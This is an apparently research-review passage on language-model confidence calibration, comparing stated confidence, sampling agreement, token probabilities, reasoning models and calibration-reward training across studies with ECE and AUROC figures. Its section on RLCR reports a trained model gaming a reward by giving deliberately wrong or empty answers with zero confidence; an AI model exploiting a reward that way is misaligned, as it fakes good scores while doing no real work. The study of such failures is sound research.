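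Five samples also take about five times as much compute as one. In a test with up to 13 replies per question, extra replies kept helping, but by less and less. Xiong and colleagues also tried rewording the question each time, and adding misleading hints such as "I think the answer might be ..." to see whether the model changed its answer. On average, both did slightly worse than repeating the question, with AUROCs of 0.692 and 0.696 against 0.730.

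### Combining agreement with stated confidence

Sampling five replies also produces five stated confidences, which plain agreement ignores. Xiong and colleagues tested two ways of using this extra information. The first, Avg-Conf, weights each reply by its stated confidence *c*ᵢ:

$$C(a) = \frac{\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a]\,c_i}{\sum_{i} c_i}$$

Suppose three replies give the answer 12 at 90% confidence and two give 15 at 60%. Plain agreement gives 12 a score of 60%, while Avg-Conf gives it 270/390, or 69%. The stated confidences affect the Avg-Conf score only when the answers differ. If all five replies agree, the score is 100%, even if each reply stated only 50%.

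Pair-Rank works with the top-K prompt and uses the order of the guesses instead of their stated probabilities. Its assumption is that a model may know which of two answers is likelier even when its percentages are inflated. The method looks for a probability *P* for each answer that best explains the orders seen across the replies, given that answer *u* should come before answer *v* with probability

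$$\frac{P(u)}{P(u) + P(v)}$$

An answer with a probability of 0.6 should thus come before one with 0.2 in three quarters of the replies.

On six datasets with GPT-4, Pair-Rank improved calibration, with an average ECE of 0.069 against 0.120 for plain agreement, but it made almost no difference to error detection (AUROC of 0.676 against 0.669). Avg-Conf beat plain agreement at error detection on five of the six datasets, and on business ethics it raised AUROC from 0.563 to 0.844. But on GSM8K it lowered AUROC from 0.844 to 0.410, which is worse than guessing, and this drop cancelled out the gains on average.

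Xiong and colleagues recommend Avg-Conf for error detection but don't explain GPT-4's result on GSM8K. The same problem didn't appear with GPT-3.5 and chain of thought, where Avg-Conf scored 0.925 on GSM8K, about the same as agreement alone. Over five datasets, Avg-Conf raised GPT-3.5's average AUROC from 0.730 to 0.745, so stated confidence added a little to agreement among five samples. The GPT-4 result is still a good reason to check the combination on graded answers before relying on it.

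### Why the two 2023 papers seem to disagree

Tian and colleagues concluded that stated confidence was typically better calibrated than the alternative, while Xiong and colleagues found it overconfident and poor at predicting failure. Both conclusions can be true, and the measurements differ less than the conclusions suggest. With one guess, GPT-4's ECE in Tian and colleagues' tests was 0.024 on TriviaQA, 0.201 on SciQ and 0.350 on TruthfulQA. Its average in Xiong and colleagues' tests was 0.180, lower than the SciQ and TruthfulQA figures. The comparison is rough because Tian and colleagues' definition of ECE mentions squaring the gaps between confidence and accuracy. GPT-4's ECE was much lower on TriviaQA because it answered most of those questions correctly, so its high confidence was usually justified.

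The two groups also judged success differently. Tian and colleagues compared verbalised confidence with agreement among ten samples, so even GPT-3.5's large calibration error on TruthfulQA counted in favour of the verbalised method. Xiong and colleagues compared verbalised confidence with an ideal, and treated an ECE above 0.25 or an AUROC below 0.6 as a serious shortfall.

Sampling also compared better with verbalised confidence in the later paper, because a model that solves an arithmetic problem five times may give different answers and so reveal a mistake, whereas it may repeat a memorised falsehood every time.

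Tian and colleagues reported an area under the selective-accuracy curve of 0.879 for GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, and Xiong and colleagues reported an average AUROC of 0.551. The gap between these scores overstates the difference in error detection because the first measure, unlike AUROC, also depends on the model's accuracy.

Prompt wording accounts for some of the difference in calibration. In *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs*, Yang, Tsai and Yamada (2024) tested 17 prompts with 11 models and ten datasets. They compared, on the same questions, Tian and colleagues' one-guess prompt, which asks for a probability, and Xiong and colleagues' simplest prompt, which asks for "your confidence in this answer". Tian and colleagues' prompt gave better-calibrated numbers, especially with larger models.

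Yang and colleagues found that asking for a probability helped models with 7 or 8 billion parameters most, and that more elaborate prompts made things worse. Larger models did best with a prompt that combined the probability wording, a reminder to consider the question's difficulty and the model's own knowledge, and five worked examples. With this prompt, their stated confidence was off by about 7 percentage points on average.

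The worked examples may have helped mainly by showing a wider range of numbers. Yang and colleagues chose the examples' confidences (8%, 24%, 47%, 77% and 89%) to cover the scale. One example even gives 89% to "Environment of Italy" as the answer to a question asking for Europe's largest silk-producing country. When a model's confidences are nearly all too high, examples that include low ones can reduce ECE without teaching the model anything about its mistakes.

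Yang and colleagues didn't report AUROC. They measured how much the confidence scores varied, but scores can vary without being related to correctness. Their breakdown of the Brier score is more informative. Resolution, the part that reflects differences in accuracy between confidence levels, was low for most models and rose only marginally with the combined prompt. That prompt did visibly separate GPT-4o's confidence in its right answers from its confidence in its wrong ones. In general, though, stated confidence stayed high as average accuracy fell from about 90% on the easiest dataset to 50% on the hardest. Larger models were better calibrated mostly because they were right more often.

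### Words against token probabilities

Tian and colleagues had to estimate most models' token probabilities from samples. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, tested four models whose token probabilities were available: Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and two versions of GPT-3.5. Each model answered questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches, with a short answer followed by "certain" or "uncertain". For the token measure, Ni and colleagues averaged the log probabilities of the answer's tokens and counted the answer as certain if the average was above a cut-off. They chose the cut-off that worked best on a fifth of the questions and tested it on the rest.

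For the chat version of GPT-3.5, the stated word matched the answer's correctness 52.5% of the time, and the token measure matched it 67.4% of the time. The token measure also did better for the other three models. However, these scores overstate its advantage, because its cut-off could be adjusted to how often each model was wrong. Llama 2 got 30% of the questions right, so marking every answer "uncertain" would have scored 70%. The token measure scored 73% with its tuned cut-off, and the model's own words scored 45%.

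The published figures for GPT-3.5 also allow a fairer comparison. The model wrote "uncertain" after about 27% of its wrong answers and 13% of its right ones. The token cut-off flagged 77% of the wrong answers, but also 47% of the right ones. Treating each as a two-level score gives an AUROC of about 0.57 for the words and 0.65 for the cut-off. So the token probabilities carried more information about errors, but their advantage was smaller than the gap between the headline scores. Rank correlations with correctness, which need no cut-off, were also higher for token probabilities for every model except Mistral.

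Verbalised confidence and token probabilities agreed only weakly on individual questions, with rank correlations between 0.22 and 0.37. The best cut-off for token probabilities varied a lot between datasets, and finding it required graded answers to similar questions. Verbalised confidence didn't require graded answers, but it could be badly wrong on obscure facts. When Ni and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the name of a celebrity's parent and asked it to name a child of that person, it was right 13% of the time and wrote "certain" 44% of the time.

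### SimpleQA and its Chinese counterpart

By late 2024, leading models did so well on TriviaQA that it was no longer useful for comparing them. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 harder factual questions, each with a single undisputed answer. One question is which US television station first showed the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect* (KVOS-TV). The question writers kept a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, was wrong.

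Wei and colleagues tested calibration with the prompt "Please provide your best guess and a confidence score between 0% to 100%". The model had to return the answer and the number as two labelled fields. They sorted the answers into 15 equal ranges of confidence and plotted the accuracy in each. For all four models shown, accuracy rose with stated confidence but stayed well below it. GPT-4o was better calibrated than GPT-4o mini, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, was better calibrated than the smaller o1-mini.

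That ordering partly reflects how much the models knew. In the main test, GPT-4o answered 38% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o mini only 9%, so the small model would have had to state very low confidence to be calibrated. OpenAI also kept questions because GPT-4 models got them wrong, which lowers such models' accuracy at every confidence level. A model that is well calibrated on general trivia could therefore look overconfident on SimpleQA. Humanity's Last Exam, a later benchmark built from questions that leading models had failed, has the same problem.

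Wei and colleagues published the curve without an AUROC. A rising curve shows that stated confidence carries some information, but if most answers fall in the top few confidence ranges, confidence may still separate right answers from wrong ones poorly. Wei and colleagues also asked each question 100 times and compared the frequency of the most common answer with its accuracy. For o1-preview the two were roughly equal, so on these questions answer frequency was much better calibrated than stated confidence, but it took 100 queries per question instead of one.

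He, Li and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in *Chinese SimpleQA*, a set of 3,000 questions in Chinese. They filtered questions less strictly, dropping one only if four strong models all answered it correctly. GPT-4o and o1-preview were again better calibrated than their smaller versions. Among Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, calibration improved with each increase in size, from 3 to 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters. Accuracy rose in the same order, from 16% to 48%, so this result can't separate better self-assessment from better knowledge either. Every model was overconfident at all stated confidence levels above 50%.

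A model can also express doubt by declining to answer, which SimpleQA's main test allowed. GPT-4o mini declined to answer 1% of the questions and got 90% wrong. o1-mini got about as many right but declined 28%, so models with about the same knowledge could differ greatly in how often they expressed doubt this way.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge*, had earlier tested whether models refused questions about invented things or questions based on false premises. GPT-4 refused the most, but still answered about 35% of them. On answerable questions, confidence stated on a scale from 0 to 10 followed accuracy fairly well for closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, but only weakly for open ones such as Llama 2 and Vicuna. Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate how confident each reply sounded, and checked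 the ratings by hand. Tone was a much worse guide to accuracy than the stated number, because the models rarely hedged unless a prompt asked them to.

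## 2025: reasoning models and repeated sampling

A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers, in which it tries out alternatives, checks them and often revises earlier steps. Tian and colleagues had found in 2023 that a short explanation did not reliably improve stated confidence. In May 2025, Yoon and colleagues tested whether this longer reasoning would.

The study compared six reasoning models with ordinary assistants from the same four model families, all with about 32 billion parameters. One pair was R1-Distill-Qwen, a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1, and the ordinary Qwen2.5-Instruct. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. Two, TriviaQA and NonambigQA (unambiguous questions from Google searches), test factual recall, where long reasoning has little effect on accuracy. The other four were the mathematical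 and non-mathematical parts of MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, two difficult multiple-choice exams.

The researchers prompted each model to reason its way to an answer, then assess its confidence in that answer step by step, and finally choose one of ten confidence classes, from "Almost no chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%). Three of the reasoning models usually skipped the confidence assessment. The researchers made them do it by inserting a sentence into the models' reasoning that began "Okay, now let's assess my overall thinking process".

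### Large gains in calibration, smaller gains in ranking

Yoon and colleagues report that the reasoning models did better on all three of ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of 36 comparisons. The preprint's tables contain a fourth exception, R1-Distill-Qwen on MMLU-Pro mathematics, where ECE rose from 0.094 to 0.105. The tables also give identical figures for QwQ and Qwen3 Thinking on all six datasets, which looks like a copying mistake. Without those two models, the count is 20 of 24 comparisons.

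Over these 24 comparisons, average ECE fell from 0.243 to 0.146, while average AUROC rose only from 0.666 to 0.700. The table shows the four remaining pairs on an easy dataset and a hard one.

| Ordinary → reasoning model | TriviaQA, ECE | TriviaQA, AUROC | SuperGPQA non-mathematical, ECE | SuperGPQA non-mathematical, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.769 → 0.782 | 0.431 → 0.245 | 0.522 → 0.537 |
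| Qwen2.5-Instruct → OR1-Preview | 0.129 → 0.052 | 0.769 → 0.795 | 0.431 → 0.186 | 0.522 → 0.593 |
| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | 0.084 → 0.029 | 0.675 → 0.777 | 0.460 → 0.327 | 0.516 → 0.572 |
| EXAONE-3.5 → EXAONE-Deep | 0.130 → 0.104 | 0.749 → 0.763 | 0.494 → 0.396 | 0.567 → 0.542 |

Higher accuracy doesn't explain the better calibration on factual questions. R1-Distill-Qwen got 73% of the TriviaQA questions right and Qwen2.5-Instruct 72%. On NonambigQA, GLM-Z1 was less accurate than GLM-4 (57% against 64%) but had lower ECE and higher AUROC. The models differed in the spread of their stated confidence. Qwen2.5-Instruct put more than 80% of its TriviaQA answers in the top two confidence classes, while R1-Distill-Qwen used a wider range, though it rarely went below 55%.

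R1-Distill-Qwen's AUROC gain of 0.013 on TriviaQA is too small to count as better error detection. When Yoon and colleagues drew five fresh sets of 1,000 questions, each model's AUROC varied with a standard deviation of about 0.02. The gain also disappeared when R1-Distill-Qwen used its recommended sampling settings instead of always taking the most likely token. Its AUROC was then 0.767, just below Qwen2.5-Instruct's 0.769, though its ECE of 0.070 was still much better. GLM-Z1's gain of 0.102 is far larger than that variation. Reasoning can therefore improve the ranking considerably, but it didn't for every model.

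On the non-mathematical part of SuperGPQA, all these models were right less than half the time, and none reached an AUROC of 0.60. R1-Distill-Qwen was right on 40% of the questions. If nearly all its calibration error was overconfidence, its average stated confidence was about 65%, compared with 76% for Qwen2.5-Instruct. Its confidence was lower overall, but barely indicated which answers were wrong.

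In Yoon and colleagues' tests on TriviaQA, Tian and colleagues' four-guess prompt helped some non-reasoning models match the AUROC of their reasoning counterparts with much less computation. Qwen2.5-Instruct reached about the same AUROC as its counterpart, at 0.780, as did EXAONE-3.5, at 0.771. Their ECE remained much higher than the reasoning models', at 0.141 and 0.160. On NonambigQA, the reasoning models' AUROC was still about 0.05 higher.

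### Ten classes or a plain number

The choice of scale mattered as much as the choice of model. When Yoon and colleagues had the models write a plain probability such as 0.95 instead of choosing a class, they got the following results on TriviaQA.

| Ordinary → reasoning model, plain number | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.195 → 0.184 | 0.735 → 0.806 |
| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | 0.103 → 0.080 | 0.782 → 0.832 |
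| EXAONE-3.5 → EXAONE-Deep | 0.163 → 0.133 | 0.688 → 0.841 |

R1-Distill-Qwen's large gain in calibration almost disappeared, but its gain in AUROC grew from 0.013 to 0.071. On NonambigQA, reasoning worsened the GLM model's calibration (from 0.217 to 0.306) but raised its AUROC from 0.702 to 0.784.

Yoon and colleagues regard plain numbers as a poor way to ask for confidence, because calibration was generally worse with them. But plain numbers are the better choice for someone who only wants to flag errors, since all three reasoning models in the table ranked their answers better with them than with classes, on both factual datasets. A likely reason is that a model can separate 92% from 99% with a plain number, while the top class covers both.

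### The multiple-choice artefact

The ordinary model had the higher AUROC in three of the comparisons: GLM-4 on both mathematics datasets and EXAONE-3.5 on non-mathematical SuperGPQA. Yoon and colleagues traced this to the multiple-choice format, in which a calculated result that is missing from the options indicates an error. If an ordinary model calculated 42 and the options were 38, 40, 45 and 50, it tended to pick the closest option and lower its confidence to 85%, whereas it stated 95% whenever its own result was listed.

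The researchers call this advantage unearned. It does come from detecting real errors, but it would disappear on open questions, where there are no listed options to conflict with the model's answer. AUROC figures from multiple-choice exams may therefore overstate how well a model's confidence detects errors on open questions.

Yoon and colleagues also suggest that using only two confidence levels gives a model an advantage in AUROC, but this is doubtful. Merging several levels into one turns comparisons between answers at those levels into ties, each of which counts as half a correct ranking. This raises AUROC only if the finer levels had ranked those answers worse than chance, so a model that scores higher with two levels has ranked its answers better.

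### What the long chain of thought contributes

Yoon and colleagues tracked how confidence develops during reasoning by cutting each chain of thought at eleven points, from 0% to 100% of its length, and making the model answer immediately at each one. One question was which Athenian reformer set up the council of 500. R1-Distill-Qwen answered Cleisthenes at every point, but its confidence rose when the reasoning included the fact that he created the council, fell when Pericles came up as a possible answer, and recovered when the reasoning ruled Pericles out.

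On the two factual datasets, the reasoning models' Brier scores and AUROC improved steadily as the chain of thought progressed. The ordinary models showed no such trend, and their Brier scores on NonambigQA were best before they had written any reasoning.

The researchers then removed parts of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning and asked the model again for an answer and a confidence. GPT-4.1 produced two of the edited versions. In one, it deleted or rephrased hedges such as "I think" and "maybe". In the other, it kept only the steps that led directly to the final answer, which removed the alternatives and the backtracking.

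| R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning | TriviaQA, ECE | TriviaQA, AUROC | NonambigQA, ECE | NonambigQA, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Without the assessment of its confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| Without hedges | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No reasoning | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

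With alternatives and backtracking removed from its reasoning, the model was about as badly calibrated as with no reasoning. It still kept about half of the AUROC gain from reasoning on TriviaQA and more than 80% on NonambigQA. The reduction in overconfidence therefore seems to come from exploring alternatives, while even one-sided reasoning helps the model give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

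Removing the hedges made calibration worse but improved error detection. On TriviaQA, the model gave almost every answer a confidence of either 95% or 65%, and the answers at 95% were mostly right while those at 65% were mostly wrong. The hedges had apparently lowered its confidence in right and wrong answers alike. However, GPT-4.1 can answer many trivia questions itself, and its edits may have added some of that knowledge to the text.

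These results help explain Tian and colleagues' finding. GPT-3.5's explanations in 2023 were short and probably argued for a single answer, much like the straightened version of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning, which didn't improve calibration on TriviaQA either. Ordinary models can also benefit from the longer style. Yoon and colleagues gave each of three ordinary models three examples of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning to imitate, and GLM-4's AUROC on TriviaQA rose from 0.631 to 0.796. Qwen2.5-Instruct's rose from 0.714 to 0.784, but the 0.714 came from a two-message prompt, and the model had already reached 0.769 with the original prompt.

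### Another model can read the confidence off the trace

If a model's confidence depends on which alternatives it has written down, another model might be able to estimate that confidence by reading them. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, tested this on R1-Distill-Qwen with 270 questions, about half factual and half mathematical, from five datasets. They controlled the length of the reasoning by cutting it off at a set number of tokens or by adding "Wait," to make the model continue.

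Without reasoning, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56. This rose to about 0.80 with a few hundred tokens of reasoning and to 0.851 with about 3,400. Part of the rise came from pooling easy school problems with competition mathematics, because a model can score well on such a mixture by recognising which questions are hard. Part also came from changes in the answers, since accuracy rose from 39% to over 60%. The factual questions are a cleaner test because reasoning hardly changed accuracy there (51% to 53%), yet about 200 tokens of reasoning still raised AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84.

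Podolak and Verma compared this with semantic entropy, which measures how widely repeated answers differ in meaning. If a share *p*ᵢ of the answers has meaning *i*, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

If a model is asked where Charles Babbage was born and says Cambridge five times and London twice, its answers have an entropy of 0.86 bits. Seven identical answers would have an entropy of zero. On factual questions, the entropy of ten short answers without reasoning detected errors with an AUROC of 0.89, against 0.84 for a single reply with 200 tokens of reasoning. The two methods used a similar number of tokens in total. On mathematics the gap was wider, 0.86 against 0.73, but this doesn't make up for the lower accuracy of the short answers, which were right only 25% of the time, compared with 56% for the replies with reasoning.

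In the reading test, GPT-4o mini received the 3,400-token trace without the final answer. It listed the candidate answers in the trace and estimated how likely DeepSeek's model was to choose each one. The entropy of those estimates served as the measure of uncertainty. Its AUROC was 0.841, almost the same as the 0.851 for the DeepSeek model's stated confidence.

This suggests that a reasoning model's stated confidence need not come from private knowledge of its own state, since a separate reader of the same text can detect errors about as well. Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no directly accessible sense of its uncertainty, but their results don't establish this. On factual questions, the stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.66 before the model had written any reasoning. For the same model, Yoon and colleagues measured 0.689 on TriviaQA with the reasoning removed. Both signals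 are weak but better than guessing. The reader's uncertainty also had a rank correlation of only 0.57 with the model's stated confidence, so the two often ranked the answers differently even though they detected errors about equally well overall.

Del and colleagues found something similar in 2026 with three other reasoning models. A second pass that read and scored the whole trace had an average AUROC of 0.704 in mathematics, 0.762 in other sciences and 0.718 in the humanities. The confidence the models stated with their answers had AUROCs of 0.732, 0.772 and 0.700. Telling the second pass to look for hedges and expressions of certainty produced the worst results in all three areas, which fits Yoon and colleagues' finding that removing hedges didn't hurt error detection.

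### Overconfidence on hard questions

Mei, Zhang and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion in *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (June 2025). They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini on five datasets, including SimpleQA and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The models often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers. Their calibration looked good where accuracy was high and poor on questions that needed specialist knowledge. Xiong and colleagues had found the same pattern in ordinary models two years earlier.

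This doesn't contradict Yoon and colleagues' comparison, because Mei and colleagues didn't test ordinary counterparts, and a reasoning model can be less overconfident than its counterpart while still being far too confident. In Yoon and colleagues' own results, for example, the four models still had ECEs between 0.186 and 0.396 on non-mathematical SuperGPQA. Mei and colleagues also relied on calibration measures (ECE and the largest gap in any single bin), so their results provide little evidence of how well confidence ranked the answers.

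The two groups seem to disagree more directly about longer reasoning. Mei and colleagues found that raising the models' reasoning effort from low to medium to high made them more overconfident, especially on questions they got wrong. This may be because the set of wrong answers changed. Extra effort may correct mainly the mistakes a model made with low confidence, leaving those it made with high confidence. Average confidence in wrong answers would then rise even if no individual judgement got worse. Yoon and colleagues found that forcing a model to continue after it had finished reasoning didn't reliably improve its Brier score. The benefit therefore seems to come from considering alternatives at all, and further effort doesn't necessarily add to it.

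Mei and colleagues also had each model review its chains of thought and reassess its confidence without changing its answers. In the stricter prompts, they told it to search for flaws. The reassessment improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but made it worse for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a developer would have to test the method on each model.

Reasoning models may also have a smaller advantage on easy factual questions than Yoon and colleagues' pairs suggest. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) compared the averages of a group of reasoning models and a group of instruction-tuned models on datasets that included TriviaQA and SciQ, and found only minor differences. It attributes this to short factual questions needing little multi-step reasoning. Yoon and colleagues found clear calibration gains on the same kind of question, but they compared models from the same family and required all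 of them to reason about their confidence. Group averages can hide such a gain because the models in the two groups also differ in other ways.

### Adding a second sample

Repeated sampling had detected GPT-3.5's arithmetic errors far better than the model's stated confidence did. Extra samples take a lot of computation with reasoning models, so Del and colleagues measured how much a few of them help detect errors. They tested three open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, on 17 tasks. They generated ten replies to each question and repeatedly drew one, two, five or eight of them at random.

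They compared three scores. The first was the average confidence stated in the replies that gave the most common answer, and the second was self-consistency (SC). The third combined the two with a weight λ, which they set to one half:

$$\text{combined} = \lambda\,\text{SC} + (1-\lambda)\,\bar{c}$$

Here *c̄* is the average stated confidence. These are the average AUROCs.

| | 1 reply | 2 replies | 5 replies | 8 replies |
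|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, stated confidence | 0.713 | 0.734 | 0.797 | 0.814 |
| Mathematics, agreement | – | 0.706 | 0.761 | 0.794 |
| Mathematics, combined | – | 0.842 | 0.868 | 0.884 |
| Other sciences, stated confidence | 0.738 | 0.758 | 0.779 | 0.783 |
| Other sciences, agreement | – | 0.666 | 0.732 | 0.755 |
| Other sciences, combined | – | 0.802 | 0.815 | 0.820 |
| Humanities, stated confidence | 0.685 | 0.704 | 0.723 | 0.726 |
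| Humanities, agreement | – | 0.633 | 0.693 | 0.713 |
| Humanities, combined | – | 0.749 | 0.764 | 0.770 |

In all three areas, combining both signals from two replies detected errors better than using either signal alone from eight replies. Combining them from eight replies instead of two added only 0.02 to 0.04.

The formula shows why sampling just two replies helps so much. If the replies agree, the combined score is 0.5 + 0.5*c̄*. If they differ, it is 0.25 + 0.5*c̄*. An answer with differing replies can therefore outrank one with matching replies only if its stated confidence is more than 50 points higher, which rarely happens when a model seldom states less than 50%. In practice, agreement sorts the answers into two groups, and stated confidence ranks them within each group. This may also be why the exact weight made little difference in Del and colleagues' tests, as long as both signals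 had some weight.

The mathematics average needs some caution because one of its three tasks contains only 60 problems, from the AIME competition for school students. Stated confidence did unusually badly on that task (0.664 for one reply), while agreement did unusually well (0.826 for two). Without AIME, the gain in mathematics from one reply to two combined replies falls from 0.129 to 0.079, not much more than the 0.064 in the other two areas. The weakness on AIME was partly due to the wording of the prompt, since Del and colleagues got clearly better results there with a simpler one.

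The subject of the questions affected error detection more than the number of samples did. A single stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.792 on engineering and business questions but only 0.574 on law. Combining stated confidence with agreement across eight replies raised the AUROC on law to only 0.681. Law was one of the few subjects where agreement did clearly better than stated confidence (0.668 against 0.594 with eight replies).

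Agreement among samples was less useful for these models than it had been for GPT-3.5. On GSM8K's arithmetic problems, agreement among five replies had an average AUROC of 0.682, compared with 0.927 for GPT-3.5. Del and colleagues also found that agreement was a weaker signal when gpt-oss-20b reasoned at length than when the same model reasoned briefly. This is probably because a long chain of thought corrects the slips that would make short replies differ, leaving mistakes that the model tends to repeat.

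For Qwen3-30B-A3B, an extreme case, agreement between two replies to each GSM8K problem had an AUROC of 0.570. For a score with only two levels, this means the replies agreed just 14 percentage points more often when the chosen answer was right than when it was wrong. Using eight replies raised the AUROC only to 0.597. The model's stated confidence, averaged over eight replies, had an AUROC of 0.777, and adding agreement raised this only to 0.780.

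## 2025 and 2026: training models to report their own errors

Unlike rewording the prompt or drawing more samples, training changes the model itself. In 2022, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence as calibrated percentages. By 2025, researchers were adding stated confidence to the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models, because the standard version does not reward a model for expressing doubt.

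### Why rewarding only right answers encourages guessing

In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem several times and a program checks each final answer. Training then makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Usually a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, so, as on most benchmarks, a guess can raise the score but never lower it. The stated confidence doesn't affect the score, so a model isn't penalised for claiming 99% after every guess.

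In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. After training on correctness alone, the model got 63% of the test questions right, with an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model that always states 100% confidence and is right 63% of the time would get exactly these scores.

### A reward for stating the true probability

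In July 2025, Damani and colleagues proposed RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence from the usual score:

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

Here *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence. The penalty for a wrong answer is 0.9025 at 95% confidence and 0.01 at 10%.

The penalty is the Brier score of a single answer, which is a proper scoring rule. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, the average reward is

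$$p - \bigl[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\bigr] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The second term is zero when *q* equals *p*, so reporting the true probability gives the highest average score. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% scores 0.36 on average and stating 95% scores 0.36 − 0.35² = 0.2375.

A deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence avoids the penalty but scores exactly 0. An honest attempt scores *p*² on average, so the model always does best on average by giving the answer most likely to be right. This incentive depends on the point for correctness. When Damani and colleagues trained with the penalty alone, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero.

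A logarithmic penalty is also a proper scoring rule, but it can bring the problem back. It charges −ln *q* for a right answer and −ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one, so an honest attempt earns on average

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

This comes to −0.30 for an answer with a 20% chance of being right and −0.19 for one with a 50% chance. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence scores 0, so an honest attempt scores better on average only if its chance of being right is above about 65%. A larger reward for right answers would lower that threshold but never remove it, because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit.

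Damani and colleagues demonstrated this with a guessing game. They gave Qwen2.5-7B up to five draws from a hidden distribution over five options and asked it to predict the next one. The instructions also allowed an answer of −1, which could never be right, with zero confidence. After training on 10,000 games with the logarithmic penalty, the model answered −1 almost every time, which gave it perfect calibration and an accuracy of zero. With the squared penalty, it kept choosing among the five options and got 34.4% right, with an ECE of 0.02.

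The collapse didn't happen on HotpotQA, where the logarithmic version was only slightly worse than RLCR (59.5% accuracy against 62.1%, and an AUROC of 0.68 against 0.69). Damani and colleagues believe that whether it happens depends on the data and the size of the model. The instructions probably mattered too, since the game's prompt included an explanation of the trick.

### What RLCR changed

For the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of these, so that the model often had reason for doubt. The model had to reason, answer, analyse what might be wrong and then state its confidence as a number. The unfamiliar tasks came from six other datasets, including TriviaQA, SimpleQA and GSM8K.

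| | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Unfamiliar tasks: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Trained on correctness alone | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Same model, token probability of the answer | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 53.9% | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Same model, separate error classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
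| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR made the model's stated confidence far more useful with almost no loss of accuracy. On HotpotQA, however, the token probabilities of the model trained on correctness alone detected errors slightly better, even though they were terribly calibrated. RLCR detected errors better on the unfamiliar tasks, where it also beat the classifier, a second network of the same size trained only to predict errors. Its calibration transferred less well to these tasks, with an ECE of 0.21, which is still high.

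The methods ranked differently when Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics. RLCR raised AUROC from 0.47 to 0.67, but the classifier reached 0.78. On unfamiliar tasks, RLCR did better, scoring 0.60 to the classifier's 0.55.

The gains also varied between models. With OLMo-2-7B, RLCR cut the ECE on HotpotQA from 0.38 to 0.09 but raised AUROC only from 0.51 to 0.58. Qwen3-8B also reached 0.58, up from 0.53. Both models did better on the unfamiliar tasks, with AUROCs of 0.65 and 0.71.

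The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis of uncertainty did. Asking the model trained on correctness alone to write such an analysis lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model still had an ECE of 0.09 when prompted to skip the analysis.

### ConfTuner: the same idea without reinforcement learning

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, applied the squared penalty through ordinary fine-tuning. When a model is about to write its confidence, it assigns a probability π*ᵢ* to each number *i* from 0 to 100. ConfTuner works out what each number would cost, given whether the answer was right, and averages the costs:

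$$\text{loss} = \sum_{i=0}^{100} \pi_i \left(c - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

After a wrong answer, the loss is 0 for a stated confidence of "0" and 1 for "100", so training moves probability towards low numbers. Li and colleagues prove that the expected loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to its true chance of being right. ConfTuner needs only a grade for each answer, unlike Lin and colleagues' method. Training used 2,000 HotpotQA answers and took four minutes on four graphics processors.

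These are averages over HotpotQA and four unfamiliar datasets.

| | ECE, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.277 → 0.108 | 0.592 → 0.674 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.378 → 0.287 | 0.616 → 0.686 |
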